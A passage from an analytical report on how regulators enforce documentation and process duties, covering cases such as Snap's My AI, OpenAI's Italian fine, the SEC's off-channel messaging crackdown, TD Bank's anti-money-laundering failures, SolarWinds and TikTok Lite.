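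On 22 November Snap submitted a fifth assessment, with a much more detailed account of how My AI used data, the risks to children and how each precaution would help. The ICO found that this assessment complied with the law and closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or an order. It made no finding on whether My AI complied with the rest of the law. In its closing statement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with such risks before bringing products to market.

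The case shows that an authority can challenge a poor document as well as a missing one. The ICO challenged the content of Snap's assessments by comparing them with the four elements that Article 35 requires: a description of the processing, an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks, and measures to address them. The threat of an order was enough to make Snap improve its assessment. Snap also changed its privacy policy and the notice that users see when they first open My AI, but the ICO did not test whether the chatbot had become safer.

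It also gave firms a reason to choose a milder word for a risk they sincerely believe is high. Snap would have faced no charge under Article 36 if its staff had written "medium" in the first version. This incentive is an example of Arlen and Kraakman's problem of firms fearing their own findings.

### OpenAI in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed the chat histories and payment information of some users, 440 of them in Italy, to other users. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It suspended the ban in April on several conditions, including a public information campaign. In November 2024, after a wider investigation, it fined OpenAI €15 million.

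The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) sets out the charge that OpenAI should have identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data before training began, and no later than 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT. OpenAI submitted a data protection impact assessment dated 19 May 2023, with a first draft from 24 February that year, and an undated assessment of its "legitimate interests", the legal basis it relied on. Neither document showed that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis before the launch.

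Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that the Garante's final decision found the documents inconclusive for this reason. The accountability principle required OpenAI to show that it had made the choice in time, so the Garante did not have to prove otherwise. The Garante could also rely on the DPIA's date without arguing about its quality.

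OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it before the launch because it had no office in the EU and offered no service there. It said it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer product. It argued that the duty to document its legal basis arose only once people in the EU began to use ChatGPT as a service.

OpenAI also disputed the charge that it had failed to report the breach. It had notified the DPC in Ireland on 23 March, within 72 hours, with a breakdown of affected users by country, and had assumed the DPC would tell the Garante. But OpenAI had not yet opened its Irish subsidiary, so in the Garante's view it had to notify each national authority directly. The Garante also treated OpenAI's emails to affected users as an admission that the risk was high, because the GDPR requires such messages only in high-risk cases. OpenAI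 said it had sent them voluntarily.

According to Lewis Silkin, €9 million of the fine was for unlawful processing and €320,000 for the unreported breach. The remaining €5.68 million, almost 18 times the penalty for the unreported breach, was for failing to comply with measures the Garante had ordered in 2023. BP's settlement with OSHA was similar, in that breaking a specific promise to the regulator cost the company more than the original violations. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period.

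OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had not been competent to make it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. The DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante imposed the fine. The court held that the Garante had started the case lawfully but should have transferred it to Ireland when the DPC recognised the subsidiary.

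The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that were already complete, such as the missed notice, and had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The Rome court decided the case on whether an authority had adopted a final decision before the lead authority changed, not on whether the breaches were complete or continuing. In the AKM case, by contrast, a similar distinction between completed and continuing violations had determined whether OSHA acted too late over a missing log entry.

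The judgment leaves the original charges undecided. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the charges to pass to the DPC, which could use the same documents and dates. The Garante's page for its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) carries only a notice that the authority has temporarily removed the decision from its website.

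### What the counts of fines show

The law firm CMS maintains the largest of the public lists of GDPR fines cited here. Its *Numbers and Figures* (2026) records 2,685 fines with complete details by 1 March 2026, totalling about €6.11 billion. The most common reason for a fine was the lack of a sufficient legal basis for using data, followed by breaches of the general principles and then by inadequate security. Very few fines were for failing to cooperate with the authority, appoint a data protection officer or have a required contract with a supplier that handles data.

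These figures support the view that authorities seldom punish process breaches alone, but they are less precise than they look. CMS assigns each fine to one of nine types. One type covers breach notices, but none is specific to missing processing records or DPIAs, so those cases are counted under broader types.

Fines that cover several violations are also hard to classify. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker entry *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* classes the entire €251 million fine as a security case, although it also cites Article 33. Only €11 million of the fine was for the faulty breach notice and missing log, but a count by type would attribute none of it to them, and a count by cited article would attribute all of it. Decisions that divide the fine by article avoid both errors, and a few of them give a rough idea of what share of fines is for process violations.

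In August 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) issued a decision against the HSE, the public health service, which kept patients' paper records in outside storage. The DPC's news page *Data Protection Commission fines MTCH €11 million*, which also covers the HSE decision, lists fines of €300,000 for poor security and €300,000 for keeping data too long. The HSE was also fined €30,000 for breaching the duty to notify the DPC and €15,000 for breaching the duty to tell the people affected.

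| Case | Fine for reporting and logging | Total fine | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | €450,000 | €450,000 | 100% |
| Meta, 2024 | €11 million | €251 million | 4.4% |
| OpenAI, 2024 (annulled in 2026) | €320,000 | €15 million | 2.1% |
| HSE, 2026 | €45,000 | €645,000 | 7.0% |

Four cases are too few to establish a general rate, and three of them come from one authority. They suggest that the charge matters most when it is the only charge. In the three cases that included other charges, dropping it would have changed the total by 7% or less.

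CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) finds that authorities increasingly use cyberattacks and data breaches as occasions to examine a firm's security and accountability as a whole, which supports the idea of process duties as hooks. It also reports exceptions in which authorities imposed substantial fines over missing or inadequate DPIAs for facial recognition and other biometric systems, including one against the airport operator Aena. Authorities seem more likely to enforce the DPIA duty on its own when the technology itself worries them, as My AI did.

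All these figures depend on what authorities choose to publish. Spain accounts for 1,048 of the 2,685 fines (39%), which may reflect a stricter authority or fuller publication. CMS notes that some countries publish fines of a few hundred euros, while others seem to publish only large ones. In some countries, publication is a separate penalty. CMS concludes from random checks and official statistics that the true number of cases is probably much higher than its own count. Academic datasets built from the same published decisions have the same gaps.

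The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. A fine for a missing record will usually be small if there were no victims, so a country that publishes only large fines will tend to leave it out. The lists therefore probably understate stand-alone enforcement, though nobody can tell by how much.

Fines are also a small part of what authorities do. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases in the European Economic Area led to one between 2018 and 2023, according to EDPB data cited in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025, carried out 244 inspections and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. A count of fines doesn't measure how often inspectors learned something useful from requesting a processing record, and it excludes cases like Snap's, in which the authority obtained a better DPIA without a fine.

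### Three court rulings from 2023

The CJEU's three rulings from 2023 affect the five uses in different ways. In the first, Case C-60/22, the court held that a missing processing record does not make the processing unlawful. A German court had asked whether it could use an asylum seeker's electronic file even though the migration office had apparently not kept a complete record. The CJEU added that such a gap does not in itself breach the accountability principle as it applies to lawfulness.

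This limits the record's use as evidence, because an authority cannot infer from a missing record that a firm misused data. It also makes it harder to treat a missing record as a breach of Article 5(2), which carries the 4% ceiling on fines. The authority can still bring a separate charge under Article 30, where the ceiling is 2%. The reasoning probably does not undermine the earlier €17 million Meta decision, because Meta could not readily show what its security measures had been, which is a broader failure than one missing record.

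Case C-340/21, about the hacked Bulgarian tax agency, strengthened the shift in the burden of proof. The organisation has to prove that its security was appropriate, so gaps in its records count against it even if no law required those particular records. Interserve had a similar problem with its penetration tests. But a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. Firms therefore have a reason to keep good records, because a firm that has them can suffer a serious breach and still win.

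Case C-807/21 concerned a fine of more than €14 million that Berlin's authority imposed on the property company Deutsche Wohnen over its tenants' data. The CJEU held that a fine requires intent or negligence. This narrows the use of process duties as separate charges, because a firm can no longer be fined merely for having a gap in its records. A business that lost its breach log in a fire would have a good defence if it had a sensible backup system that also failed.

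Few firms will have such a good excuse, and the threshold for negligence is low. Snap's explanation would be an interesting test of that threshold. The CJEU's ruling did not bind the ICO, which did not have to decide the point, but a mistake that a company repeats in four versions of a document could well be negligent.

The requirement also makes process records more useful as evidence. A training policy, an earlier warning or a log entry about a previous incident can show that a firm knew, or should have known, what it had to do. The ICO's finding that Interserve was negligent relied partly on policies that the company had written but did not follow.

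### Proposals to relax the duties

In May 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting organisations with fewer than 750 employees from record-keeping under Article 30, except for processing likely to create a high risk. The current exemption covers organisations with fewer than 250 employees, but they lose it if their processing is more than occasional, poses a risk to people or involves sensitive data. Few of them benefit in full, because paying staff every month involves regular processing.

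A broader package of proposals followed in November 2025. At present, a firm must report a breach to the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the proposals, it would have to report only breaches likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. It would report through a single EU portal. It would still have to log every breach.

The member states settled their position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate the final text with the other institutions, so firms could not yet rely on the longer deadline or the higher threshold.

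Supporters of lighter duties argue that the GDPR is expensive and that much of the paperwork protects nobody. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in September 2025 that the GDPR had raised European firms' data costs by about 20% compared with those of US firms, according to PPC Land. That estimate covers the whole regulation, so records and breach notices can account for only part of it. A better argument is that lighter duties could save the authorities time. An office like Portugal's, with thousands of open cases and two fines a year, might achieve more if it received fewer notices about misdirected emails. CIPL argued similarly when it urged authorities to concentrate on outcomes.

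The fines also suggest that the separate charges matter little. None of the decisions examined here depended on a missing Article 30 record. Twitter's notice came five days after the date by which the DPC thought the company should have known of the breach, so it would have missed the new deadline as well as the old one.

The main objection is that the higher threshold lets a company decide whether its own breach is serious enough to report. Interserve thought its breach did not pose a high risk to the people affected, although the attackers had reached the bank details and health information of up to 113,000 of them. OpenAI also said its 2023 breach was not high-risk. Both companies notified an authority under the existing rule. A company that made the same judgement under the proposed rule could have concluded that it did not need to notify one.

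Authorities would then lose a way of learning about breaches, as well as a possible charge. The DPC's €17 million case against Meta began with 12 breach notices in six months, and some of those breaches might have fallen below the new threshold. A series of minor breaches can reveal a weakness that no single one does. The breach log would still contain them, but an authority needs a reason to ask for it. It might hear of a breach from a complaint or from the press, as the Garante did with OpenAI, but small breaches at little-known firms seldom make the news.

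Reducing the records required under Article 30 would also make breaches harder to investigate. An investigator who arrived after a breach at a firm with 600 employees would have no ready list of what data the firm held, why it held it and who received it. The firm would have to reconstruct that information while dealing with the breach, and the investigator would have no earlier record to check its account against.

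## Expansion and retreat in United States financial enforcement, 2021 to 2026

European authorities seldom fine firms only for missing records. The SEC did so in about a hundred cases between December 2021 and January 2025, because financial firms had not kept messages that employees sent from their own phones. It then largely abandoned the policy. In the same years, US authorities won a record-breaking penalty from a bank with a weak anti-money-laundering programme, but failed in an attempt to treat cybersecurity as a form of accounting control.

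### JPMorgan's missing messages

US broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or themselves, must keep the communications that relate to their "business as such". That phrase has been in the rule since 1961, but the SEC has never defined it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. In 2001 the SEC said that a message's content and audience determine whether a firm must keep it, whatever the medium.

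On 17 December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $125 million for breaking this rule. The SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) says that employees discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and that the firm kept none of these messages. Managing directors and other supervisors, whose job included enforcing the policy, used their own devices too. The same day, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2021), which regulates US derivatives markets, ordered JPMorgan to pay another $75 million for related failures.

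The breach had already damaged other cases. During the same period, SEC staff sent JPMorgan subpoenas and voluntary requests in numerous investigations, and the firm often did not search its employees' phones. JPMorgan acknowledged that some evidence reached the staff late or not at all. An SEC enforcement official said the failures had hindered several investigations, which the announcement did not name.

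This breach did not require JPMorgan to obstruct anyone. By contrast, the CFTC sued a trader in February 2021 for allegedly misleading its staff about messages he had deleted from a personal device after the staff asked him to preserve them.

The SEC opened investigations into record-keeping at other financial firms and invited them to report themselves, rather than charging firms only when missing messages obstructed a particular inquiry.

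### About a hundred cases

The SEC usually announced the resulting settlements in batches.

| Date | Authority | Firms | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | SEC and CFTC | JPMorgan | $200 million |
| September 2022 | SEC | First large batch | $1.1 billion |
| September 2022 | CFTC | 11 institutions | More than $710 million |
| September 2024 | SEC | 11 firms | $88 million |
| January 2025 | SEC | 12 firms | $63 million |

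The figures for September 2022 come from Alston & Bird (2024) and the CFTC (2022). Sidley's *Latest Wave of SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* reports that the SEC had charged more than 40 firms and imposed over $1.6 billion in penalties by the end of September 2023. The SEC's annual review, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), gives a final SEC total of 95 actions and $2.3 billion. Later rounds therefore brought in much less than the early cases.

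The average was about $24 million per action. Mookherjee and Png's model favours routine checks and modest fines for small offences. A missing message looks like a small offence, but a bank whose traders rig prices over WhatsApp gains a great deal if nobody can recover the chat, so a modest fine might not persuade it to keep a record. This argument fits JPMorgan, where supervisors ignored the rule for years, better than it fits a firm that was trying to comply.

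### The dispute over Qatalyst

Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps* describes how Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank, had been trying to comply since 2008. The firm banned business messages on unapproved channels and trained staff at least once a year. In 2017 it introduced a text-messaging system that kept copies, and in 2020 it required staff to use company devices for business. Employees had to certify their compliance every year, and the firm disciplined those who failed to retain messages. Some employees still used unapproved apps. Qatalyst reported itself, and in September 2024 the SEC found it in breach but imposed no fine.

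In its order, the SEC faulted Qatalyst for monitoring too weak to ensure that staff were "always" following its policies. Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the two Republican commissioners, objected that this standard "equates reasonableness with perfection". They argued that even a well-intentioned firm could face charges repeatedly, and that the SEC should rewrite the rules instead. They also asked whether the law should exempt texts that have replaced spoken office chatter, and warned that checking employees' phones could intrude on their privacy. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) points out that the order did not explain what more Qatalyst should have done.

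Peirce called the crackdown a "cash cow", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Texting Crackdown a 'Cash Cow' for the SEC* (2024). Uyeda called the penalties "astonishing" because investors had suffered no harm, according to Law360's *SEC's Uyeda Criticizes 'Astonishing' Texting Probe Fines*. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Action* (2024), Pham said that the CFTC had no evidence of a breach of its own rules in a case against Piper Sandler's hedging business, and was piggybacking on an SEC investigation into matters outside the CFTC's remit.

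Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during most of the crackdown, defended the policy when he announced the JPMorgan settlement. He said that records had been essential to supervising the markets since the 1930s and that traders in the 2013 foreign exchange scandal had used unofficial channels to break the law. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, answered the complaint about Qatalyst more directly. Global Relay's *$118 million in SEC and CFTC fines continues off-channel comms crackdown* quotes him as saying that Qatalyst's failures involved senior leaders and continued after the JPMorgan case, but that the firm escaped a fine because it tried to comply, reported itself and fixed the problem.

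The objection about harm is weaker than it seems, because nobody can tell whether a lost message concealed a fraud, and JPMorgan's admissions show damage to investigations. The objection about perfection is more serious. If almost every firm is in breach, the regulator can choose whom to charge, and the public learns little about how a firm behaves from a finding of breach. In a speech reposted as Bond Case Briefs' *Hoping for Change* (2026), Peirce later said the SEC had "claimed that virtually everyone had violated our recordkeeping rules".

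### From stand-alone enforcement back to a hook

The SEC announced its last major settlements over messages in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration. Paul Atkins, the new chairman, had criticised the policy. In its annual review under him, the SEC called these cases a misallocation of resources that had identified "no direct investor harm". In March 2026 Uyeda told investment advisers that the agency would no longer prioritise stand-alone cases about messages, and would pursue people who caused harm or were highly likely to (Nicodemus, 2026). According to Katten's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry*, Peirce cited the crackdown as an example of what the agency should not do.

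But the SEC did not release firms from their earlier settlements. Apex Clearing had settled in August 2024 and agreed to compliance measures that brought it under costly heightened supervision by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. The 12 firms that settled in January 2025 avoided that supervision. Apex and others asked for the same terms, but in April 2025 the SEC refused all 16 applicants, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Denies Motion to Amend and Stay Settled Orders Over Off-Channel Communications*. The vote was two to one, with Peirce dissenting. The majority attributed the requests to "settlor's remorse" and said that settlements had to be final.

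In *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), decided on 25 August, the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal to reopen the settlement. The court held that better terms for later firms were not the kind of change in fact or law that justifies reopening one. Supervision under a settlement can therefore continue after the policy that led to it has ended.

The SEC also kept the record-keeping charge in a fraud case involving Arete Wealth Management, a broker-dealer. It alleged that people connected with the firm had recommended shares in a fraudulent oil and gas offering without telling investors how they were paid, and that some of them had used text messages to hide these sales from the firm. The record-keeping claim was the only charge against the firm itself (Choe and Patrone, 2026, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*). Arete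 argued that the phrase "business as such" was too vague to enforce and quoted the SEC's own commissioners against the agency.

In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois rejected both arguments. He thought the messages were plainly about a broker's business, since they concerned customers, investments and fundraising, and he refused to excuse misconduct because it was common in the industry. He dismissed one fraud theory, which relied on the use of texts to conceal the sales, but let the record-keeping charge proceed. He also allowed a charge that individual employees had helped Arete break the rule, because they knew Arete banned texting and he could infer they knew it would not keep the messages. The ruling only allowed the claims to go forward, but it shows the advantage of a separate record-keeping charge, which can survive when part of a fraud claim fails.

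The rule itself may change. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, asked for amendments in its *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025), arguing that the settlements had shown how hard compliance was. In July 2026 the SEC put changes to the record-keeping rules for broker-dealers and investment advisers on its agenda and labelled both "deregulatory". ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the agency had scheduled the proposals for October and that one would clarify or remove the "business as such" test. A clearer definition would answer much of Peirce and Uyeda's complaint, but a much narrower one could leave investigators without messages like those they had needed from JPMorgan.

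FINRA kept enforcing its rules in the meantime. In January 2026, it fined another broker-dealer $750,000 over messages, according to Choe and Patrone.

### TD Bank's anti-money-laundering programme

Besides records and cash reports, the Bank Secrecy Act now requires each bank to run an anti-money-laundering programme. It must adopt written policies and controls, appoint a compliance officer, train staff continuously and arrange independent tests. Since 2018 it has also needed procedures for understanding its customers and keeping that knowledge current. The bank uses the programme to spot suspicious transactions and report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

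As with other management-based regulation, each bank designs its own programme, and it is usually harder to prove that a programme is weak than that it is missing. At TD Bank, the US retail arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, the weaknesses were large enough to be fairly easy to prove.

On 10 October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate programme, to fail to file accurate cash reports and to launder money. Its US holding company pleaded guilty to causing the programme and reporting failures. The Department of Justice said that senior executives had held the compliance budget flat while the bank's profits and risks grew. From 2014 until late 2022 the bank added no new scenarios to the software it used to detect suspicious transactions. The software also excluded domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and several other kinds of payment.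 Between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank did not monitor about $18.3 trillion of transactions, or 92% of its volume.

Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The largest deposited over $470 million, much of it in cash at branches, and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Staff filed cash reports on these deposits but left out the name of the man who made them, the detail investigators most needed. In another scheme, five employees helped a network by issuing dozens of bank cards, and the launderers used cards to withdraw money from cash machines in Colombia.

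The programme charge against TD Bank exposed the underlying harm, as the charge over false accounts had done at Siemens. TD Bank also pleaded guilty to the substantive offence, which Siemens's parent company did not.

Several authorities shared the penalty:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.43 billion fine and $452 million forfeiture |
| FinCEN | $1.3 billion |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the national bank regulator | $450 million |
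| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million |

These sums total about $3.8 billion, but the authorities credited some payments against others, so the bank paid about $3.1 billion. The Justice Department reduced its penalty by 20% for cooperation and improvements to the programme. It gave no credit for voluntary disclosure, because TD Bank had made none, and limited credit for cooperation, because the bank had been slow to pass on relevant concerns during the investigation. If the reduction applied only to the fine, the fine before the reduction was about $1.79 billion.

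The fine could grow so large partly because the Bank Secrecy Act counts some failures as a new violation on each day they continue. The Attorney General said this was the first time the department had imposed a daily fine on a bank. By contrast, the missing injury records in the AKM case did not count as continuing violations.

As part of the settlement, TD Bank also accepted five years of probation and an independent monitor. The national bank regulator barred its two US banking subsidiaries from growing beyond $434 billion in combined assets. Such a cap may cost a large bank more than a fine would.

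TD Bank's programme was only partly a hook, because bank examiners check these programmes routinely. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had warned about its monitoring for years, and FinCEN had fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious transactions linked to a Florida fraud. The bank did not correct the weaknesses these checks found, and the severe penalties came only after investigators had traced the laundering.

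In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to limit enforcement over less serious failures by separating the duty to establish a programme from the duty to carry it out. A bank that had designed its programme properly would generally face enforcement only for a significant or systemic failure in running it. TD Bank would probably still have faced enforcement under that rule, since its software left most transactions unchecked for six years. The change would protect banks from charges over isolated gaps, the same protection Peirce and Uyeda wanted for Qatalyst. It would also make the programme charge harder to prove, because investigators would have to show how far a failure extended. A Senate bill introduced in October 2025 would raise the threshold for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000.

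### Cybersecurity as an accounting control

The SEC meanwhile tried to extend another old process duty to cybersecurity, using the internal-controls provision it had used against Siemens. That provision requires accounting controls, including limits on who has access to a company's assets. Computer systems and software are assets in the ordinary sense. If the provision covered them, the SEC could charge almost any listed company that suffered a serious hack with letting unauthorised people in.

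The agency first used a modest version of this idea in 2018, when it reported on nine companies that together had lost nearly $100 million after staff obeyed fraudulent emails and sent money to criminals. It brought no charges but warned companies to consider such threats when designing their accounting controls. That advice stayed close to the statute, because the companies had made payments that their managers had not really authorised.

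In June 2024 R.R. Donnelley & Sons, a marketing and printing company, settled SEC charges that its accounting controls and its procedures for deciding what to disclose were inadequate. It paid $2.125 million without admitting or denying the findings. The charges concerned the company's response to a hack. In late 2021 its security software raised alerts, and an outside contractor passed some of them on, but staff did not isolate the infected computers. The attackers took 70 gigabytes of data, some of it belonging to 29 clients. They stole no money from the company, which found no evidence that they had reached its financial systems.

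Peirce and Uyeda dissented again, arguing that accounting controls protect the assets involved in a company's transactions and that the computers in this case were not that kind of asset. They accused the SEC of using the provision like a Swiss Army knife. R.R. Donnelley had settled, so no court had to decide whether they were right.

A court considered the question a month later in the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a Texas maker of network management software. Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's Orion product, which up to 18,000 customers installed before SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. It alleged that SolarWinds had misled investors about its security, and that weak passwords and poor control over access to its systems violated the internal-controls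 provision.

On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan rejected the SEC's accounting theory. He reasoned that the word "accounting" limited the kind of control Congress meant, and that the rest of the provision concerned transactions and financial records. A password policy might be vital to a software company, but it does not help the company keep accurate accounts. He noted that the SEC's reading would also allow it to regulate padlocks on storage sheds and background checks on night guards, since these protect assets too.

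The judge also dismissed the charge over disclosure procedures. SolarWinds had a system for ranking security incidents and reporting serious ones to management. Staff had ranked two incidents too low, but he did not accept that these errors proved the system was deficient. By contrast, a single missing entry in an OSHA injury log was itself a violation.

The difference between SolarWinds and Arete is the wording of the two duties. The broker-dealer rule covers "communications", so it could apply to text messages, which did not exist in 1961. The internal-controls provision covers "accounting" controls, and a judge declined to read that word as covering computer security. A process obligation can therefore apply to new technology without new legislation, but only if its text describes the relevant record or procedure. Settlements can hide this limit for a time, because a company may prefer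 to pay $2 million rather than test the regulator's interpretation in court.

### The statement on SolarWinds's website

The judge allowed one part of the case to continue, which concerned a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds had published on its website since late 2017, mainly for customers. The statement said the company enforced complex passwords and gave employees only the access they needed for their work. According to the SEC, employees had often ignored the password rules, one important password was "solarwinds123", and many people had administrator rights they did not need. Internal presentations, some of them by Brown, had described serious problems with access to critical systems.

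Engelmayer held that these allegations, if true, could show securities fraud by both the company and Brown. It did not matter that SolarWinds wrote the statement for customers, because investors could read it too. The SEC could not use the accounting provision to require SolarWinds to have good passwords, but it could still accuse the company of lying about its passwords.

The Security Statement was specific, which made it easier to test against the company's records. An investigator can check, for example, whether a company limits administrator rights to people who need them. The judge dismissed claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which SolarWinds praised its commitment to security, because those statements were too vague to mislead a reasonable investor. Massey Energy's statement that it strove to comply with safety rules had posed a similar problem for prosecutors in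 the Blankenship trial.

SolarWinds had described its controls to the public, so its internal presentations about poor access controls became evidence that it knew the description was false. If it had published nothing, the presentations might only have embarrassed the company.

A charge of this kind is still much harder to prove than a missing record. The SEC had to show that the statement was false in a way that mattered to investors, and that SolarWinds and Brown knew this or were reckless about it. The judge had assumed the SEC's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. SolarWinds denied them and later argued that the evidence showed it had generally followed the practices it described. No court resolved that dispute. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the whole case and cannot sue again over the same claims. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on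 any other case.

In October 2024, three months after the ruling, the SEC settled with four other companies affected by the Orion attack: Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast. It accused them of playing down the intrusions in their public filings, and they paid between $990,000 and $4 million each. Unisys, for example, had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew that hackers had already taken data. These cases concerned descriptions of an incident, not of security procedures, but they relied on the same principle that a company with no duty to have a particular safeguard can still break the law by misdescribing what it has or what happened.

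This principle gives companies a reason to publish less or write more vaguely. SolarWinds could have avoided the surviving claim by saying only that it took security seriously. A regulator that wants to check public statements against internal records therefore needs a law requiring companies to describe their procedures specifically.

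## Risk assessments and incident reports from platforms and driverless-car firms, 2023 to 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to send their regulator a written description of their risks and safeguards every year. The UK's Online Safety Act imposes similar duties on a much wider range of websites, and US rules require companies that operate driverless cars to report crashes. Authorities have since acted against firms that could not produce the required document, wrote a poor one, or left out the most important fact.

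### What the largest platforms must write down

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, 2026). The European Commission designates these services and enforces the rules against them. It designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its list of supervised services. The strictest rules begin to apply four months after designation, so OpenAI's first risk assessment is due around the end of December. The Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, so it now oversees OpenAI under both laws.

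Article 34 requires a platform to assess the "systemic" risks of its service at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to users' mental health. The platform must also do this before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request. Article 35 adds a substantive obligation to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

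Each platform must also pay for a yearly independent audit. If the auditor's opinion is anything other than positive, the platform has a month to say what it will change or why it won't. The public sees the risk assessment only after the audit, which can be more than a year after the platform wrote it.

A platform that ignores a simple request from the Commission for further information risks no fine, but one that gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 1% of its yearly turnover. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine a platform up to 1% for failing to answer, and can add daily penalties. The maximum fine for breaching the main duties is 6%, whether the breach is a bad risk assessment or bad safeguards. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a missing DPIA carries at most half of the highest fine.

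### TikTok Lite, April to August 2024

TikTok Lite is a smaller version of the video app, designed for slow connections. It reached France and Spain in March 2024 and let adult users earn points that they could exchange for vouchers or gift cards, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU launches probe, threatens to suspend TikTok Lite app’s ‘addictive’ rewards*. Users earned points by watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The European Commission suspected that the rewards could be addictive, particularly for children who got past the age limit.

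On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for the risk assessment it should have carried out before the launch. CDE Almería's *Commission asks TikTok for more details on risk assessment* (2024) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for the assessment and 26 April for other information. A company that already has a document can send it within a day, so the short deadline also tested whether the assessment existed.

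TikTok missed the deadline on 18 April. Because this was a simple request, the Commission could not fine it for failing to answer.

On Monday 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and demanded the assessment again, this time by decision. TikTok had until 23 April to send it and until 3 May to provide the other information requested. Euronews (2024) reported that a late reply could bring a fine of up to 1% of turnover and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

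The Commission also said it intended to suspend the rewards programme throughout the EU until it had assessed the programme's safety. TikTok had until 24 April to argue against this, according to SCL's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok regarding Tiktok Lite*. The missing assessment had in effect shifted the burden of proof to the company. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, said he was ready to act unless TikTok provided "compelling proof of its safety" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

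TikTok itself suspended the programme on 24 April. On 5 August the Commission closed the case without a fine by accepting TikTok's commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that circumvented the withdrawal (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). The commitments are legally binding, so the Commission could penalise a breach without showing that a new programme was addictive.

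### Did the missing document or the suspected harm matter more?

Under the DSA, the Commission can order interim measures such as a suspension only if it has preliminary grounds to find an infringement and the case is urgent because users risk serious damage. When it threatened a suspension, the missing risk assessment provided those grounds, and the suspected effect on mental health made the case urgent.

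The TikTok Lite case was much faster than the Commission's broader investigation of TikTok's addictive design because it involved a required document. It lasted 105 days from start to finish, while the broader investigation opened on 19 February 2024 and did not reach preliminary findings until 6 February 2026. The Commission has to study how people use an app to prove that it is addictive, but it could suspect a breach over TikTok Lite because TikTok had not sent the risk assessment.

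But the threat of suspension probably did more to change TikTok's conduct than the threat of a fine for a late document. TikTok could have avoided the fine by sending the assessment, but to avoid a suspension order it had to persuade the Commission or stop the programme. It also lost fairly little by withdrawing the programme, which was new and operated in only two EU countries. It would have lost much more by giving up its main app's recommendations.

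The assessment may have existed. *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*, a request by Mateescu for access to documents, quotes the August decision as referring to a TikTok risk assessment dated 31 March 2024, which TikTok said set out the results of a preliminary assessment made before the launch. If so, TikTok's failure was not producing the document when asked. The date doesn't show whether TikTok assessed the risks before the launch, because a company can write up an earlier assessment after a launch or write its first one then. The Garante faced a similar problem with OpenAI's undated assessment of its legal basis.

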